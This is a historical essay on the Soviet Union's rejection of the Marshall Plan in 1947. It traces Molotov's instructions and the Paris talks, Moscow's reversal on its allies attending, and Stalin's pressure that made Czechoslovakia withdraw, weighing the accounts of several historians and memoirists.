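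On 21 June officials prepared a draft of the instructions for the Paris delegation, the Soviet government's *Instructions to the Soviet Delegation at the Meeting of Foreign Secretaries* (1947). Molotov sent the instructions to Stalin on 25 June and admitted in a covering letter that they were "insufficiently worked out". The dates cast doubt on Parrish's view that the instructions came from Varga's analysis and Novikov's reporting. By his own account Varga submitted his report on 26 June, and the draft already contained much of the Soviet position before Novikov sent his second cable.

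According to the draft, the delegates' main task was to find out what the Americans were offering. They were to ask how much aid there would be and whether it would come as dollars, goods on credit or something like Lend-Lease, under which the United States had supplied its wartime allies without immediate payment. They were also to ask whether the Americans would control how countries spent the money, and whether it would go to individual governments or to a European organisation. V. I. Yerofeyev, who had worked in Molotov's secretariat, told Narinsky in 1992 that Molotov wanted an arrangement like Lend-Lease, without conditions if possible.

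Most of the remaining clauses dealt with what the delegates should oppose. They were to reject American or international inspectors and any terms that infringed a country's sovereignty, including the kind the United States had imposed on Greece and Turkey. They were not to discuss general tariff cuts. They also had to resist any plan that would hold back Eastern European industry or restore prewar economic relations, in which the region sold raw materials to western factories. This last concern had some basis, since Clayton and Kennan both saw the East mainly as a supplier of food, coal and raw materials.

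The two sides also wanted different institutions to run the programme. Under the draft, the delegates were to secure a role for the Economic Commission for Europe, which Clayton had already rejected as a forum. They were also to oppose involving the International Bank, which he was relying on for long-term loans. If the Europeans divided the aid among themselves, the delegates were to ask them to consider each country's losses and contribution to victory.

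On Germany, the draft repeated the Soviet position from the Moscow conference. Under that position, no recovery plan should use German resources until the occupying powers had agreed on the country's economic unity and fixed the amount and timing of reparations, including those from current production. The Soviets also wanted immediate four-power control of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. They were willing to lift limits on civilian industry so that Germany could pay reparations faster, which was close to what the Americans had proposed that spring. But they insisted that German questions stay with the four occupying powers, among whom the Soviet Union had a veto.

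The final instructions seem to have been stricter than the draft in at least two ways. In the draft, officials accepted an all-European plan if it was built from individual countries' requests, and they expected someone to work out which needs Europe could meet itself and which required American supplies. By 25 June the delegates had orders not to let the ministers evaluate or confirm any country's resources, and to limit the meeting to establishing what each country needed and whether the United States could provide it. They also had orders to object to any discussion in Paris of using German resources for other countries.

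No available document explains the change. Novikov's second cable came between the two versions, but it is an unlikely explanation. He had advised Moscow to seek a leading part in writing the programme, and the delegates could hardly do that if they refused to discuss one. The two versions are also hard to compare exactly, because Parrish attributes several clauses to the 25 June text but cites archive pages that hold the 21 June draft. Some of those clauses may not be in the final version.

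### How open was Moscow to a deal?

Parrish and Narinsky disagree about what the instructions meant for the talks. Parrish considers the Soviet position cautious but moderate, and thinks Soviet participation remained possible if the West made concessions on reparations and accepted loosely coordinated national requests. Narinsky thinks the ban on reviewing resources had ruled out an agreement before the ministers even met.

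Narinsky's reading fits the wording better, because delegates who could discuss only needs could not help draft a joint programme. But these were instructions for opening a negotiation, and Molotov could ask Moscow for new ones. Stalin had told Marshall in April that long disputes could end in compromise, and he may have expected the same here.

*The tragedy of American diplomacy* (Cox and Kennedy-Pipe, 2005) goes further than Parrish and argues that the Soviet Union still wanted a cooperative relationship with the United States. The documents from June support the narrower claim that Moscow wanted American credits and was prepared to negotiate for them, but wanted each country to receive them separately and without outside supervision of its economy.

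How far Stalin would have gone is uncertain. Molotov's note on Varga's report lists Stalin among eight recipients, but Parrish could not establish whether he read it or whether he changed the delegation's instructions. Narinsky, who had access to some papers from the Russian presidential archive, cites the Politburo's decision of 21 June but reports nothing of the discussion behind it. In the documents Parrish used, Stalin first gives his own view of the plan in the minutes of a meeting with Czechoslovak ministers on 9 July, and by then he had turned against it.

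## The three-power talks in Paris, 27 June to 2 July

Molotov flew into Paris on 26 June with three planeloads of aides, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire*. His delegation numbered more than 100 people. Parrish takes its size as a sign that the Soviet leaders had not yet decided to refuse, because Molotov could have stalled or formally refused with far fewer. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because Molotov also had orders to find out exactly what the Americans were offering, and a large staff would have helped with that even if he expected to refuse.

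He met Bevin and Bidault in five sessions, on 27, 28 and 30 June and on 1 and 2 July. No American took part.

### The first two sessions

Molotov opened mildly, and in his first speech he mainly pressed for a clearer outline of the American programme, which neither of the other ministers could give him. A French diplomat remarked after the first day that the Soviets wished "at all costs" to avoid giving France or Britain a valid pretext for a break. This behaviour is consistent with a government that wanted a deal, but also with one that expected the talks to fail and did not want the blame.

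According to Papers Past's *Gloomy Start European Talks*, a newspaper report of 28 June, the French had a plan ready for a central committee to direct four or five others, which would study food, transport, coal and electric power. The committees would first work out how much Europe could supply for itself by exchanging goods and services, and then how much equipment it needed from outside. French officials hoped to set this up quickly and avoid long discussions about Germany. The British had a similar plan and were also in a hurry. Before the talks opened, reporters expected them to demand that a draft programme reach Washington by 1 September.

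After the second session, on Saturday 28 June, the ministers adjourned until Monday. They told reporters almost nothing, and *L'Aube*, the newspaper of Bidault's party, complained that the secrecy was endangering the conference. At a banquet that weekend, Molotov said hopes for success were justified and that all three men had the will to overcome the obstacles.

He was less hopeful in a telegram to Moscow after the second session. Bidault had apparently suggested that the French and Soviet proposals did not differ fundamentally, and Molotov reported answering that they did. Under the Soviet proposal, the ministers and any committees they set up would discuss only questions directly related to American aid. The French also wanted to draw up programmes covering each country's domestic economy and its trade with the others. The talks eventually broke down over this difference, which Molotov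 had identified before he received any intelligence about British and American intentions.

### The intelligence cable of 30 June

Early on Monday morning Molotov received a coded cable from Andrei Vyshinsky, one of his deputies. It contained an intelligence report on Clayton's talks with British ministers in London the week before. Narinsky, who quotes the cable from the Russian presidential archive, lists five points on which the Americans and British had supposedly agreed:

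- They would treat the Marshall Plan as a plan to rebuild Europe, and would not simply continue the United Nations relief programme.
- Separate committees for coal, steel, transport, and agriculture and food would carry out the work under one main committee.
- The organisation would operate outside the United Nations, because Germany was not a member.
- Germany was still the key to the European economy, so any recovery plan had to rest partly on it.
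- Both governments would oppose paying reparations to the Soviet Union from current German production.

Narinsky judges the information accurate and notes that the Soviet Union had well-placed informants in the British Foreign Office. Other evidence supports much of it. The British proposed such a system of committees in Paris, and Clayton had already ruled out the United Nations' Economic Commission for Europe. The stated reason for avoiding the commission is more doubtful, because Clayton had given a different one in May. Germany's absence from the United Nations was also a weak objection, because the commission's field of work specifically included Germany, as the Labour MP Konni Zilliacus pointed out in the Commons on 10 July (Hansard, 1947).

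The point about reparations is harder to check. The passages Narinsky cites from the British and American papers on the London talks to support his judgement concern European self-help and the idea of starting with the western countries, and none mentions reparations. The cable may have simplified the American position, which in the spring had left room for some deliveries.

The cable also made the London talks sound more settled than they were, because Clayton could not commit Congress. On 1 July Christopher Mayhew, a junior Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Clayton had brought no message from the American government on the matter (Hansard, 1947). This may have been literally true, but it gave MPs little idea of how much Clayton had discussed with British ministers.

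The five points leave out the American promise to back Britain if it went ahead without Moscow, which mattered most for Molotov's bargaining position. Molotov could learn from the points what kind of programme the British and Americans wanted, but not that they had already prepared for his refusal.

Much of the information was not new either. The press had described the French committees by 28 June, and the Associated Press account that TASS relayed that day covered Germany and reparations. The cable probably served mainly to confirm these reports through a secret channel.

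### How Molotov's line hardened

At Monday's session, Molotov said the conference should not draft a comprehensive programme for European countries. He also insisted that only the four occupying powers could discuss Germany. Narinsky attributes this firmer stand to the cable, but Molotov's instructions of 25 June had already required him to take both positions. Narinsky himself writes that the delegation followed those instructions throughout the talks.

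Molotov also presented the Soviet proposals that day. He wanted to collect information about each country's national plan and the foreign goods or credits it needed. The governments would then add up these needs and present the total to the United States. Even if the cable had convinced him that further talk was useless, he still made these proposals.

By that night Molotov no longer expected an agreement. He telegraphed Stalin that the Soviet position differed "in its essence" from the British and French one, and that he was not counting on any joint decisions. He thought Britain and France were in desperate economic difficulty and had no hope except American help. He believed Washington was demanding in return a European body through which it could interfere in other countries' economic and political affairs, and that Britain, and to some extent France, hoped to use this body for their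 own purposes.

The timing suggests that the cable made Molotov more pessimistic and gave him less reason to look for a compromise. It cannot have caused the disagreement, which he had reported to Moscow before the cable arrived. Narinsky quotes no reply from Stalin, so it is unclear who decided to end the talks, or when.

### Bidault's last attempt

On 1 July the French submitted a new draft. By then Bevin and Bidault were also assuring Molotov that the proposed organisation would not interfere in countries' internal affairs or infringe their sovereignty. Molotov later dismissed these assurances as "verbal reservations" that did not change the organisation's tasks.

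Narinsky writes that the French delegation tried hardest to find a compromise. Bidault privately hoped for a Soviet refusal, but he had French voters to consider. After meeting him in mid-June, Bevin had reported to the British cabinet that the French government's main concern was to disarm critics who might say that Russia had not been given a fair chance to join. Bidault would have made much the same offers whether he had come to want an agreement once Molotov was in Paris or was building a defence against these critics.

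### How far apart were the two sides?

The proposals overlapped more than the public quarrel suggested, but the common ground was mostly about procedure.

| Issue | Britain and France | Soviet Union | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource disclosure | Each country reports its resources as well as its needs. | Each country reports the goods and credits it needs from outside. | Some, because national plans already included targets for production and trade. |
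| Joint body | A steering committee of the three powers and a few other states prepares a four-year programme with the help of specialist committees. | Committees may deal with American aid, but may not draft economic plans. | Both sides accepted committees but disagreed about their powers. |
| Germany | The programme makes use of German resources. | The four occupying powers decide, and reparations come first. | None. |
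| Who speaks to Washington | The steering committee seeks American help in drafting one programme. | Governments send their national requests together as a package. | Both sides expected a single submission from Europe. |

Zilliacus argued in the Commons that the two sides could have negotiated an agreement. National plans already covered production, exports, imports and trade treaties. If governments had collected these plans as Molotov proposed, they would have had most of the data needed for the programme that Britain and France wanted. *New Times*, a Soviet journal, had described the Soviet proposal as a coordinated programme based on national plans and estimated needs. This matters because Molotov's office ran the journal, according to a former Soviet official whom Parrish interviewed.

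Zilliacus criticized both sides, calling Molotov's attitude negative and stonewalling and the British attitude brusque. In his view, each side had stated its opening position and modified it slightly, but neither had seriously tried to reconcile the two.

Mayhew replied for the government that the talks had broken down because the Soviets wanted only a statement of requirements. Britain and France also wanted a statement of Europe's resources and how its countries could help themselves. This is the better explanation, because the sides disagreed about what to do with the information as well as who should collect it. Suppose France and Belgium had both planned to use the same German coal. Under the Soviet procedure, each would have listed its remaining needs and left Washington to cover the total. Under the British and French procedure, the committees could first have looked for a way to share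 the coal. Congress was tired of separate requests and was unlikely to be much happier with a combined list of them.

The Soviet Union already belonged to the Economic Commission for Europe, so using it might have avoided the quarrel over the joint body. Zilliacus said Molotov had tentatively suggested using the commission and dropped the idea when the British objected. Mayhew said it had never been an issue in the talks. Both could be partly right if Molotov raised the idea briefly and did not press it. Either way, a different forum would not have settled what powers a joint body should have.

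The three ministers found no common ground on Germany. Molotov wanted assurances that German participation would neither endanger reparations nor increase German industrial capacity. His demand on capacity seems stricter than the draft instructions of 21 June, which would have let civilian industry grow. Bevin and Bidault gave vague answers but would not accept his terms. The French had hoped to keep the German question out of the talks, but they could not plan Europe's coal supply without counting German coal.

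### Molotov's closing statement

*Statement by Molotov (Paris, 2 July 1947)* rejected the whole Anglo-French scheme and was mostly about national sovereignty. Molotov argued that a steering committee that assessed resources and planned the main industries would take control of weaker countries' economies, and that these countries would have to obey it to receive American aid.

He gave three examples. The committee might press Poland to mine more coal to the detriment of its other industries. It might tell Czechoslovakia to produce more food and less machinery, then sell it foreign machinery at higher prices. Or it might make Norway stop developing its steel industry to suit foreign companies, as newspapers had recently reported. He had planned to support all three countries' claims to American aid.

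*Mr Molotov Says No*, a 1947 editorial in The Press, dismissed these cases as hypothetical. It found nothing in the proposals that would silence small countries or stop them from resisting with Russia's support. This was a fair point, since the British had offered the Soviet Union a place on the steering committee. Molotov claimed in his speech that Britain, France and "the countries close to them" would dominate the committee, but he did not mention this offer.

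Still, a committee that shaped the request to Washington would have had some influence over governments that badly needed the money. Zilliacus preferred the Anglo-French plan, but he thought the Soviet fear of domination was exaggerated, not "wholly fanciful". The Czechoslovak example was close to the supplier's role that Clayton and Kennan saw for Eastern Europe, although neither had proposed ordering Czechoslovakia to make fewer machines.

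Molotov also argued that European countries should rely first on their own efforts and treat foreign support as secondary. This fitted awkwardly with his 30 June proposal for a combined request for American goods and credits. The English text of his speech leaves it unclear whether he still supported that proposal. The Press judged in an editorial that Molotov had abandoned the idea that Washington might accept a different procedure.

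Molotov's complaint about Germany had a firmer basis. The steering committee would help decide how to use German resources while the reparations claims of countries that Germany had attacked remained unpaid. He also accused the western powers of separating their zones from the rest of Germany and doing nothing to speed up the formation of an all-German government. The Press answered that a ruined Germany could not pay reparations, so its recovery would help the Soviet Union collect them. Recovery would help only if the occupying powers let some of the extra output go to reparations, and Molotov had reason to doubt that they would.

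Finally, Molotov warned that Britain, France and their followers would cut themselves off from the other European states and divide the continent into two groups, and that American credits would then help some European countries against others. According to Papers Past's *Talks in Paris on the Future of Europe Fail*, *The Times* of London replied that governments which had tried to enlist the whole continent could not be blamed. Europe did divide largely as Molotov had predicted, partly because of his own refusal. Bevin and Bidault shared some of the responsibility, because they had agreed before the talks to continue without him if necessary.

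### Did Molotov walk out?

Most sources date the closing statement to 2 July, but Parrish dates it to 3 July, citing the Soviet stenographic record. The French foreign ministry's official collection, *Documents de la conférence des ministres des affaires Étrangères de la France* (1947), also gives 3 July as the end of the conference in its full title. But *The New York Times* printed the statement in its issue of 3 July, so 2 July is almost certainly right. The last session may have run past midnight, or officials may have dated their papers a day later.

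Parrish also writes that Molotov "stalked out" of the conference, and many accounts call his departure a walkout. The word is accurate in that he ended Soviet participation while Britain and France carried on, but misleading if it suggests that he lost his temper and left mid-discussion. He had received the French draft the day before, and he gave a considered rejection of it at the final meeting. Papers Past's report says Bevin and Bidault condemned his statement at the fifth session, although it confusingly dates the statement a day earlier.

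### The invitation to the rest of Europe

On 3 July, Bevin and Bidault issued a joint communiqué inviting every European state except, for the time being, Spain to help frame a reply to Marshall. The British minister Hector McNeil read it to the Commons that day (Hansard, 1947). A temporary organisation would collect information on Europe's resources and needs and draw up a recovery programme.

Britain and France kept the joint programme that Molotov had rejected, but promised to coordinate each country's resources and needs "in such manner as each freely decides". On paper, this answered part of his complaint about sovereignty, but it probably would not have satisfied him, because governments would still have to disclose their resources and the communiqué offered nothing on German reparations.

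When an MP asked why the talks had failed, McNeil answered that Bevin and Bidault had gone to "almost endless lengths" to meet Soviet claims. This description was generous, since the two men had spent less than a week on the talks, but they had delayed their own plans and given Molotov a chance to make a counter-proposal.

According to Narinsky, the formal invitations went out to 22 governments on 4 July, for a conference opening in Paris on 12 July. Caffery saw Bidault the day the invitations went out and found him ready to go "full speed ahead". Bidault planned to start by examining what the participating countries could do for themselves in coal, wheat, steel and transport. He had heard that the Swiss might stay away, and he feared that some of Moscow's allies would accept mainly to make difficulties.

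## Moscow's order to Czechoslovakia, Poland and the other allies

On 5 July the Soviet leadership instructed its allies to attend the July conference and obstruct it. By the early hours of 8 July it had told them to stay away instead, so Czechoslovakia and Poland had to abandon their plans to attend.

### Prague and Warsaw plan to attend

The Czechoslovak and Polish governments both wanted American aid, and Moscow had itself encouraged them on 22 June to take part. In the first days of July a Polish delegation under the socialist premier, Józef Cyrankiewicz, visited Prague. Hubert Ripka, Czechoslovakia's non-communist minister of foreign trade, later described the talks from exile in *Czechoslovakia Enslaved* (1950). By his account, the Polish communist minister Hilary Minc said that Molotov must have had serious reasons for leaving Paris, but that smaller countries were in a different position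 from a great power and needed American help. Minc was convinced Moscow would take this into account, and Poland's foreign minister, Zygmunt Modzelewski, also a communist, was equally sure. Ripka found this reassuring because he thought communists could predict the Soviet reaction better than Cyrankiewicz could.

The Czechoslovak cabinet voted on 4 July to attend the Paris conference. Ripka recalls that the vote was unanimous and took a few minutes. Gottwald asked only what the Soviet government thought, and Masaryk answered that he had informed Mikhail Bodrov, the Soviet chargé d'affaires, who had raised no objection. The Poles had suggested sending ministers to Paris, but Masaryk preferred to start with the ambassador there, Jiří Nosek, who was instructed to stay reserved until the plan's aims and conditions became clearer.

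Sources date Czechoslovakia's acceptance differently, probably because it had several stages. Kaplan and Mastný write in *Stalin, Czechoslovakia, and the Marshall Plan* that the cabinet approved attendance on 4 July and that its presidium, a smaller group of leading ministers, confirmed this on 7 July. Parrish dates the formal acceptance to 7 July, and the American ambassador in Moscow dated it to 8 July.

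### Three messages from Moscow

Parrish and Narinsky both quote from the cables Moscow sent to communist leaders in the following days, and Narinsky reconstructs the sequence almost hour by hour.

Moscow sent its first instructions on 5 July. Tito had decided not to attend the July conference. The Soviet party's Central Committee congratulated him on standing firm against American credits, but said he should send a delegation after all. The Yugoslavs were to attack the plan at the conference, prevent a unanimous decision, and walk out with as many other delegations as they could. Communist leaders in Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Albania and Finland received milder versions of these instructions.

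Molotov had probably been considering this tactic for some days. Milovan Djilas, a senior Yugoslav communist, later wrote that Molotov had recommended it to him in Paris during the three-power talks. The Bulgarian leader, Georgi Dimitrov, also wanted to attend, though for the sake of appearances. He told the Soviet ambassador on 4 July that refusing would let people accuse countries like Bulgaria of having no political independence.

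On the evening of 6 July Molotov asked Bierut and Tito to send envoys unofficially to Moscow to agree on a common line. A few hours later Moscow sent a second message advising all eight parties not to answer Britain and France until 10 July. Moscow explained that communist leaders in some countries opposed attending a conference without the Soviet Union.

Moscow sent the third message on the night of 7 July. It cancelled the instructions of 5 July and told the parties not to send delegations. Narinsky dates the second and third messages by the night Moscow sent them, but his archive references give the following day for each. Moscow presumably sent them after midnight, which would explain why other historians give 8 July as the date of the order to refuse.

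Moscow said it had reversed course because the British and French would not change their plans to respect the sovereignty of small countries, and because they were using the talk of recovery to build a Western bloc that included western Germany. It let each party choose its own public excuse. Moscow attributed both points to the "latest information", but neither was really new. Molotov had warned of a divided Europe on 2 July, and Bevin and Bidault had announced on 3 July that they were keeping the joint programme. Something else probably made Moscow change course between 5 and 7 July.

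Most of the other allies complied without visible trouble. According to the Soviet cables, Yugoslavia had wanted to refuse from the start, although Mastný cites a report that it had told British and French diplomats it would attend. Romania, unlike Bulgaria, gave no reason for its refusal. The Wilson Center's *Romania and the Marshall Plan* describes further Western invitations and explanations, which did not change Romania's answer. Hungary, Albania and Finland also declined. Moscow cabled its instructions for Finland to Hertta Kuusinen, a Finnish communist who did not head the government, so that cable is weaker evidence about how Finland decided.

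### Why obstruction looked too risky

The plan of 5 July required delegates to denounce an aid programme that many of their own governments wanted, and then to leave when told. A communist party could order its own members to do this, but it could not be sure that a coalition government's diplomats would obey. The prospect of American credits might have persuaded them to stay once they were in Paris.

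Czechoslovakia was the clearest case. The communists held nine of the 26 cabinet posts by Ripka's count, and Masaryk, whose ministry would have run any negotiation, belonged to no party. The Soviet ambassador in Paris, Alexander Bogomolov, warned Moscow that Nosek was a conservative who favoured the West. Narinsky uses this warning to explain the order to refuse, but he dates the cable to 10 July, two or three days after Moscow sent the order. The cable is therefore good evidence of the problem but cannot have prompted the decision. In September the Czechoslovak party's own general secretary, Rudolf Slánský, said that its position in the foreign ministry was "particularly weak".

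If the allies had attended, communists in Western Europe would also have found it hard to tell French and Italian workers that the Marshall Plan would enslave them while communist premiers in the East were sending delegates to discuss it.

Parrish thinks that the enthusiasm in Prague and Warsaw showed Stalin how incomplete communist control still was. This is plausible and fits the timing, but neither historian found a record of the Soviet leaders' discussion. Moscow also had less to gain from obstruction by then, because Britain and France had already agreed to continue without the Soviet Union and could have done so just as easily after some of its allies walked out.

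### Poland's reversal

American congressional staff later listed Poland among the ten governments that had accepted by 5 July. This seems premature, because on 7 July Modzelewski told the new American ambassador, Stanton Griffis, that his government had not made a final decision, though he felt certain it would accept and attend.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Griffis returned two days later to present his credentials to Bierut. Bierut told him the decision was still open. That evening Modzelewski called Griffis back and said Poland would not go. He argued that Britain and France would control the conference, that Poland would get little aid, and that the western governments cared more about rebuilding Germany than about helping Poland.

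Griffis did not think these were the real reasons. In Griffis (1947), *The Ambassador in Poland (Griffis) to the Secretary of State*, he told Washington that Modzelewski had been honest on Monday and that "higher authority" had since overruled him, and perhaps the whole cabinet. He described Modzelewski as extremely apologetic. Griffis was guessing from the manner of a man he had first met two days earlier, but the Russian archives support his guess. Moscow had sent its order on the night of 7 July, for immediate delivery to Bierut. Unless delivery took more than a day, Bierut already had the order when he told Griffis that nothing was final. He may have been hiding it, or waiting for his cabinet to approve it formally.

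Ripka heard from a Polish diplomat that, while the Polish cabinet was still debating, Moscow radio announced that Poland and Romania would refuse. The story is second-hand, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Parrish knew of no Polish archival documents on the decision when he wrote in 1994. According to the Wilson Center, historians have since used Polish archives, but mainly to study the three-power talks. The best evidence of Soviet pressure on Warsaw therefore still comes from Moscow's own cables.

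Warsaw may not have given up on American money. On the night of 9 July, Stalin said the Poles had told him they would accept American credits, but only if they could negotiate directly with the United States. In his cable of 10 July, Griffis also asked whether Washington wanted to see a Polish reconstruction plan. Two weeks later the United States cancelled its relief aid to Poland. Diplomats linked this to the refusal, but Marshall denied any connection, as The Press reported in *No American Aid for Poland* (1947).

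### Gottwald's protest and his private meeting with Stalin

Bodrov gave Gottwald the order to refuse on 8 July. Kaplan, writing in 1991, did not know whether Gottwald had seen it before he left for Moscow. Narinsky later found Bodrov's report of the conversation, which shows that he had.

Gottwald told Bodrov that it was too late for the cabinet to reverse its decision because "the government will not support us", meaning the communists. Vladimír Clementis, the communist state secretary at the foreign ministry, made the same point. Britain and France had received the acceptance, the newspapers had printed it, and Nosek had his instructions.

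Moscow had caused much of this difficulty by telling Gottwald on 5 July that Czechoslovakia should attend. It had also withheld that message from Masaryk. On 6 July Bodrov gave Masaryk a note about the failure of the three-power talks, and Masaryk asked him repeatedly whether Czechoslovakia should go to Paris. Bodrov answered that he had no instructions, although Molotov had addressed the 5 July message to him for delivery to Gottwald.

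A Czechoslovak delegation flew to Moscow on 9 July. Prokop Drtina, the minister of justice, went with Gottwald and Masaryk in place of Ripka, who was ill. Both men belonged to the National Socialists, a democratic party with no connection to the Nazis. Ripka's memoir dates the flight to 6 July, but this must be a slip, because he also writes that news of Poland's refusal came on the day of the flight.

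Narinsky writes that an enraged Stalin demanded that the Czechoslovaks visit Moscow. Mastný calls it misleading to say that Stalin "summoned" them, because they had planned the trip for some time. Ripka supports Mastný. He had proposed the delegation himself, to discuss a treaty that Czechoslovakia was negotiating with France, and it had already postponed its departure by three days. But in the National Security Archive's interview *Yuri Ivanovich*, a speaker who had heard about the visit from two of the delegates recalled that Moscow had left the request for treaty talks unanswered and then suddenly sent an invitation. Stalin may have used a visit that the Czechoslovaks already wanted and chosen its date.

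Gottwald almost certainly saw Stalin alone before the other delegates did. Eugen Loebl, a deputy minister who travelled with them, remembered waiting for hours while an aide insisted that Gottwald was asleep. Gottwald then walked in wearing his hat and coat and announced that he had reached an agreement with Stalin. According to the National Security Archive interview, the delegates did not learn that Gottwald was already at the Kremlin until an official came to fetch them at about eleven at night.

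These recollections contradict each other on when the others found out, but a telegram Gottwald sent to Prague at the time supports the main point. In it he reported two audiences, one shortly after arriving and one at 11 p.m. Mastný considered a private meeting plausible but unproven. Parrish cites the telegram and reads its wording as a sign that the first audience was private. According to Narinsky, Gottwald said that Stalin had furiously demanded an immediate cancellation, and Gottwald promised to deliver one.

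### The meeting on the night of 9 July

Two records of the full delegation's meeting with Stalin and Molotov survive. A Czechoslovak diplomat wrote the minutes that Kaplan and Mastný published. Bodrov wrote the Soviet version, which is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Record of I.V. Stalin's Conversation with the Czechoslovak Government Delegation* (1947). Narinsky puts the meeting at 11 a.m., clearly a mistake for 11 p.m., since the Czechoslovak minutes show that it ended at half past midnight.

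Gottwald opened as if nothing had been decided. He said his government had accepted the invitation with reservations and could still withdraw. Czechoslovakia was now the only Eastern European state to have accepted, and its government wanted to know the Soviet attitude.

Stalin admitted that he had changed his mind. He said his government had at first thought its allies should go to Paris and leave if necessary. Bodrov recorded this more bluntly as a plan to attend the conference "and then to ruin it". Reports from Soviet ambassadors had since convinced Stalin that the western powers were using the promise of credits to form a bloc and isolate the Soviet Union. Neither France nor Britain had "a kopeck", so the real creditor would be the United States.

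He also said that Prague's acceptance had surprised him, although Moscow had recommended attendance four days earlier. He may have meant that he had expected Prague to withdraw as soon as it received the new order. He may also have been speaking for the benefit of Masaryk and Drtina, who probably did not know about either cable.

Stalin then told the delegation that Czechoslovakia's friendship with the Soviet Union depended on its decision. He said that by taking part, Czechoslovakia would help isolate the Soviet Union, whatever its intentions.

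Masaryk explained why his government had accepted the invitation. Czechoslovakia depended on the West for 60 to 80 percent of its raw materials, the managers of state enterprises kept telling him not to miss a chance to get credits, and the Poles had said they were going too. But he soon stopped defending the decision and assured Stalin that every political party agreed Czechoslovakia must do nothing against Soviet interests, and that he had no doubt the government would act accordingly. He asked only whether his country might attend for one day and leave the next.

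Moscow had proposed almost the same thing on 5 July, but Stalin now refused. He said that even a brief appearance would be "a break in the front" and a success for the western powers. He added that Switzerland and Sweden were still wavering and that Czechoslovakia's attendance would influence them.

Drtina also promised that his party would support nothing directed against the Soviet Union. He then objected that Czechoslovak living standards depended on foreign trade, most of it with the West, and that people feared a break would make them poor. Trade with the Soviet Union had fallen that year. Stalin replied that Czechoslovakia was running a deficit with the West. When Gottwald said that the country had little foreign currency, Stalin laughed and said he knew it had some. He remarked to Molotov that the Czechoslovaks had hoped for credits and had not wanted to miss their chance.

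Accounts of Stalin's tone differ. Mastný thinks Stalin made his demand "rather gently" by his own standards and had little need to threaten anyone. Czechoslovakia's leaders were ready to oblige, even though no Soviet troops were stationed there and the communists did not control the government. The speaker in the National Security Archive interview, who had talked to Masaryk and to the senior diplomat Arnošt Heidrich, said that Stalin was rough and allowed no discussion. The speaker also claimed that officials had destroyed two earlier, more objective versions of the minutes.

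That claim deserves caution because the speaker was not at the meeting. The speaker remembered the word "imperialists" in the minutes, but neither published record contains it. The speaker also said Stalin would not discuss the French treaty, but both note-takers recorded a long exchange about it. Bodrov, writing separately for the Soviet side, noted no outburst either. Stalin may have already vented his anger on Gottwald that afternoon and so had no reason to repeat it.

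Stalin's tone was calm, but he was giving an order. He had tied the alliance to the Czechoslovaks' answer, and they relied on that alliance for protection against Germany. At the end of the Wilson Center Digital Archive's record, he reminded them that they had to refuse "today, i.e. July 10". Masaryk said that they would discuss it the next day and could send their opinion only by evening. Stalin told him to do it immediately.

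The delegation's original business was the French treaty. Stalin said he favoured it as long as its terms were as strong as those of Czechoslovakia's treaties with its eastern allies. He wanted France to promise automatic help, including against any ally of Germany. But when Gottwald asked whether signing would affect Soviet negotiations with Britain, Stalin said it would harm them. Mastný concludes that Stalin opposed the treaty after all.

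### What Stalin offered in return

Masaryk asked for "a kind of consolation prize" to make the retreat easier, and Stalin turned to trade. He said the Soviet Union needed pipes for oil wells and pipelines, rails for forestry railways, wagons and small electric motors. Gottwald pointed out Moscow had not been buying the glass, shoes and textiles that his country sold to the West. Stalin said it could buy those too. The harvest in Czechoslovakia was poor, and Gottwald estimated the country would need at least 300,000 tonnes of wheat. Stalin offered 200,000 tonnes, along with barley and oats.

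Bodrov did not record the grain offer, but he noted that Gottwald wanted a communiqué to mention the Soviet purchases so that others could see what the visit had achieved. After returning to Prague, Gottwald announced a five-year trade agreement. Papers Past's *Russian-Czech Trade Pact Is Announced*, a press report dated 12 July, says the two sides had worked it out in principle but not yet signed it.

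Prague had planned to send a commercial delegation to Moscow before the dispute began, so this trade agreement was not simply compensation for Czechoslovakia's withdrawal. The grain and the new orders were worth something, and Mastný goes too far when he writes that Stalin offered no gesture at all. But most of Stalin's list was goods he wanted to buy. Soviet orders would keep Czechoslovak factories busy without necessarily providing the dollars they needed for western raw materials.

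### The cancellation in Prague

The delegation's telegram reached Prague on the morning of 10 July, and the cabinet met at once. Ripka followed the session by telephone from his sickbed. Petr Zenkl, a National Socialist, presided in Gottwald's absence. Clementis demanded that the government carry out Gottwald's instructions without delay, and Zdeněk Fierlinger, a Social Democrat close to the communists, said there was nothing to debate. Another minister, Václav Majer, had telegraphed from Paris to urge his colleagues to send a delegation anyway. Ripka complains that Fierlinger did not tell them about Majer's message.

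Masaryk telephoned twice from Moscow to ask the cabinet to accept Stalin's terms. Gottwald called several times, first to demand compliance and then to insist on a unanimous vote. Zenkl protested that the government could not decide freely under such pressure.

The non-communist ministers gave in partly because they expected to lose a vote. The communists and Social Democrats had twelve votes between them, and the three other parties combined also had twelve. Ripka assumed that Masaryk and the other minister without a party, General Ludvík Svoboda, would vote with the communists.

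He also doubted that a majority would have helped. A break with Moscow might have given the communists an excuse to seize power, as they did in February 1948, and he expected no effective help from the West. He thought voters would applaud a refusal at first and condemn it once the consequences arrived. Many Czechs saw Russia as their protection against Germany, especially since the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France had let Hitler take the country's border regions. Nobody in Prague knew how much aid the Americans were offering or on what conditions. President Edvard Beneš, whom Zenkl reached by telephone, also thought they had to submit.

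The ministers argued for more than two hours over how to explain the decision. The communists wanted to present it as the government's own idea and to describe the American offer as a threat to national independence. Ripka proposed saying that the government had acted at Soviet instigation. He writes that the communists eventually accepted his side's view, but the passage he quotes from the communiqué does not mention a Soviet request. It says that the other states of central and eastern Europe were staying away, and that Czechoslovak participation could therefore be interpreted as a blow to friendship with the Soviet Union.

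Ripka's colleagues had kept the communists' propaganda out of the communiqué. But according to the minutes in Kaplan and Mastný, the wording they approved was very close to what Stalin had suggested the night before, which they may not have known.

Narinsky dates Czechoslovakia's cancellation to 11 July, after the delegation had come home. Kaplan and Ripka give 10 July, and the telephone calls from Moscow make sense only if Gottwald and Masaryk were still there. According to Papers Past, Stalin gave a dinner for the delegation in the Kremlin on Friday night, 11 July.

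Ripka's visitors compared the episode to Munich and seemed more upset by the humiliation than by the loss of aid. Most were his friends and supporters, so their reactions show how democrats felt rather than what the whole country thought.

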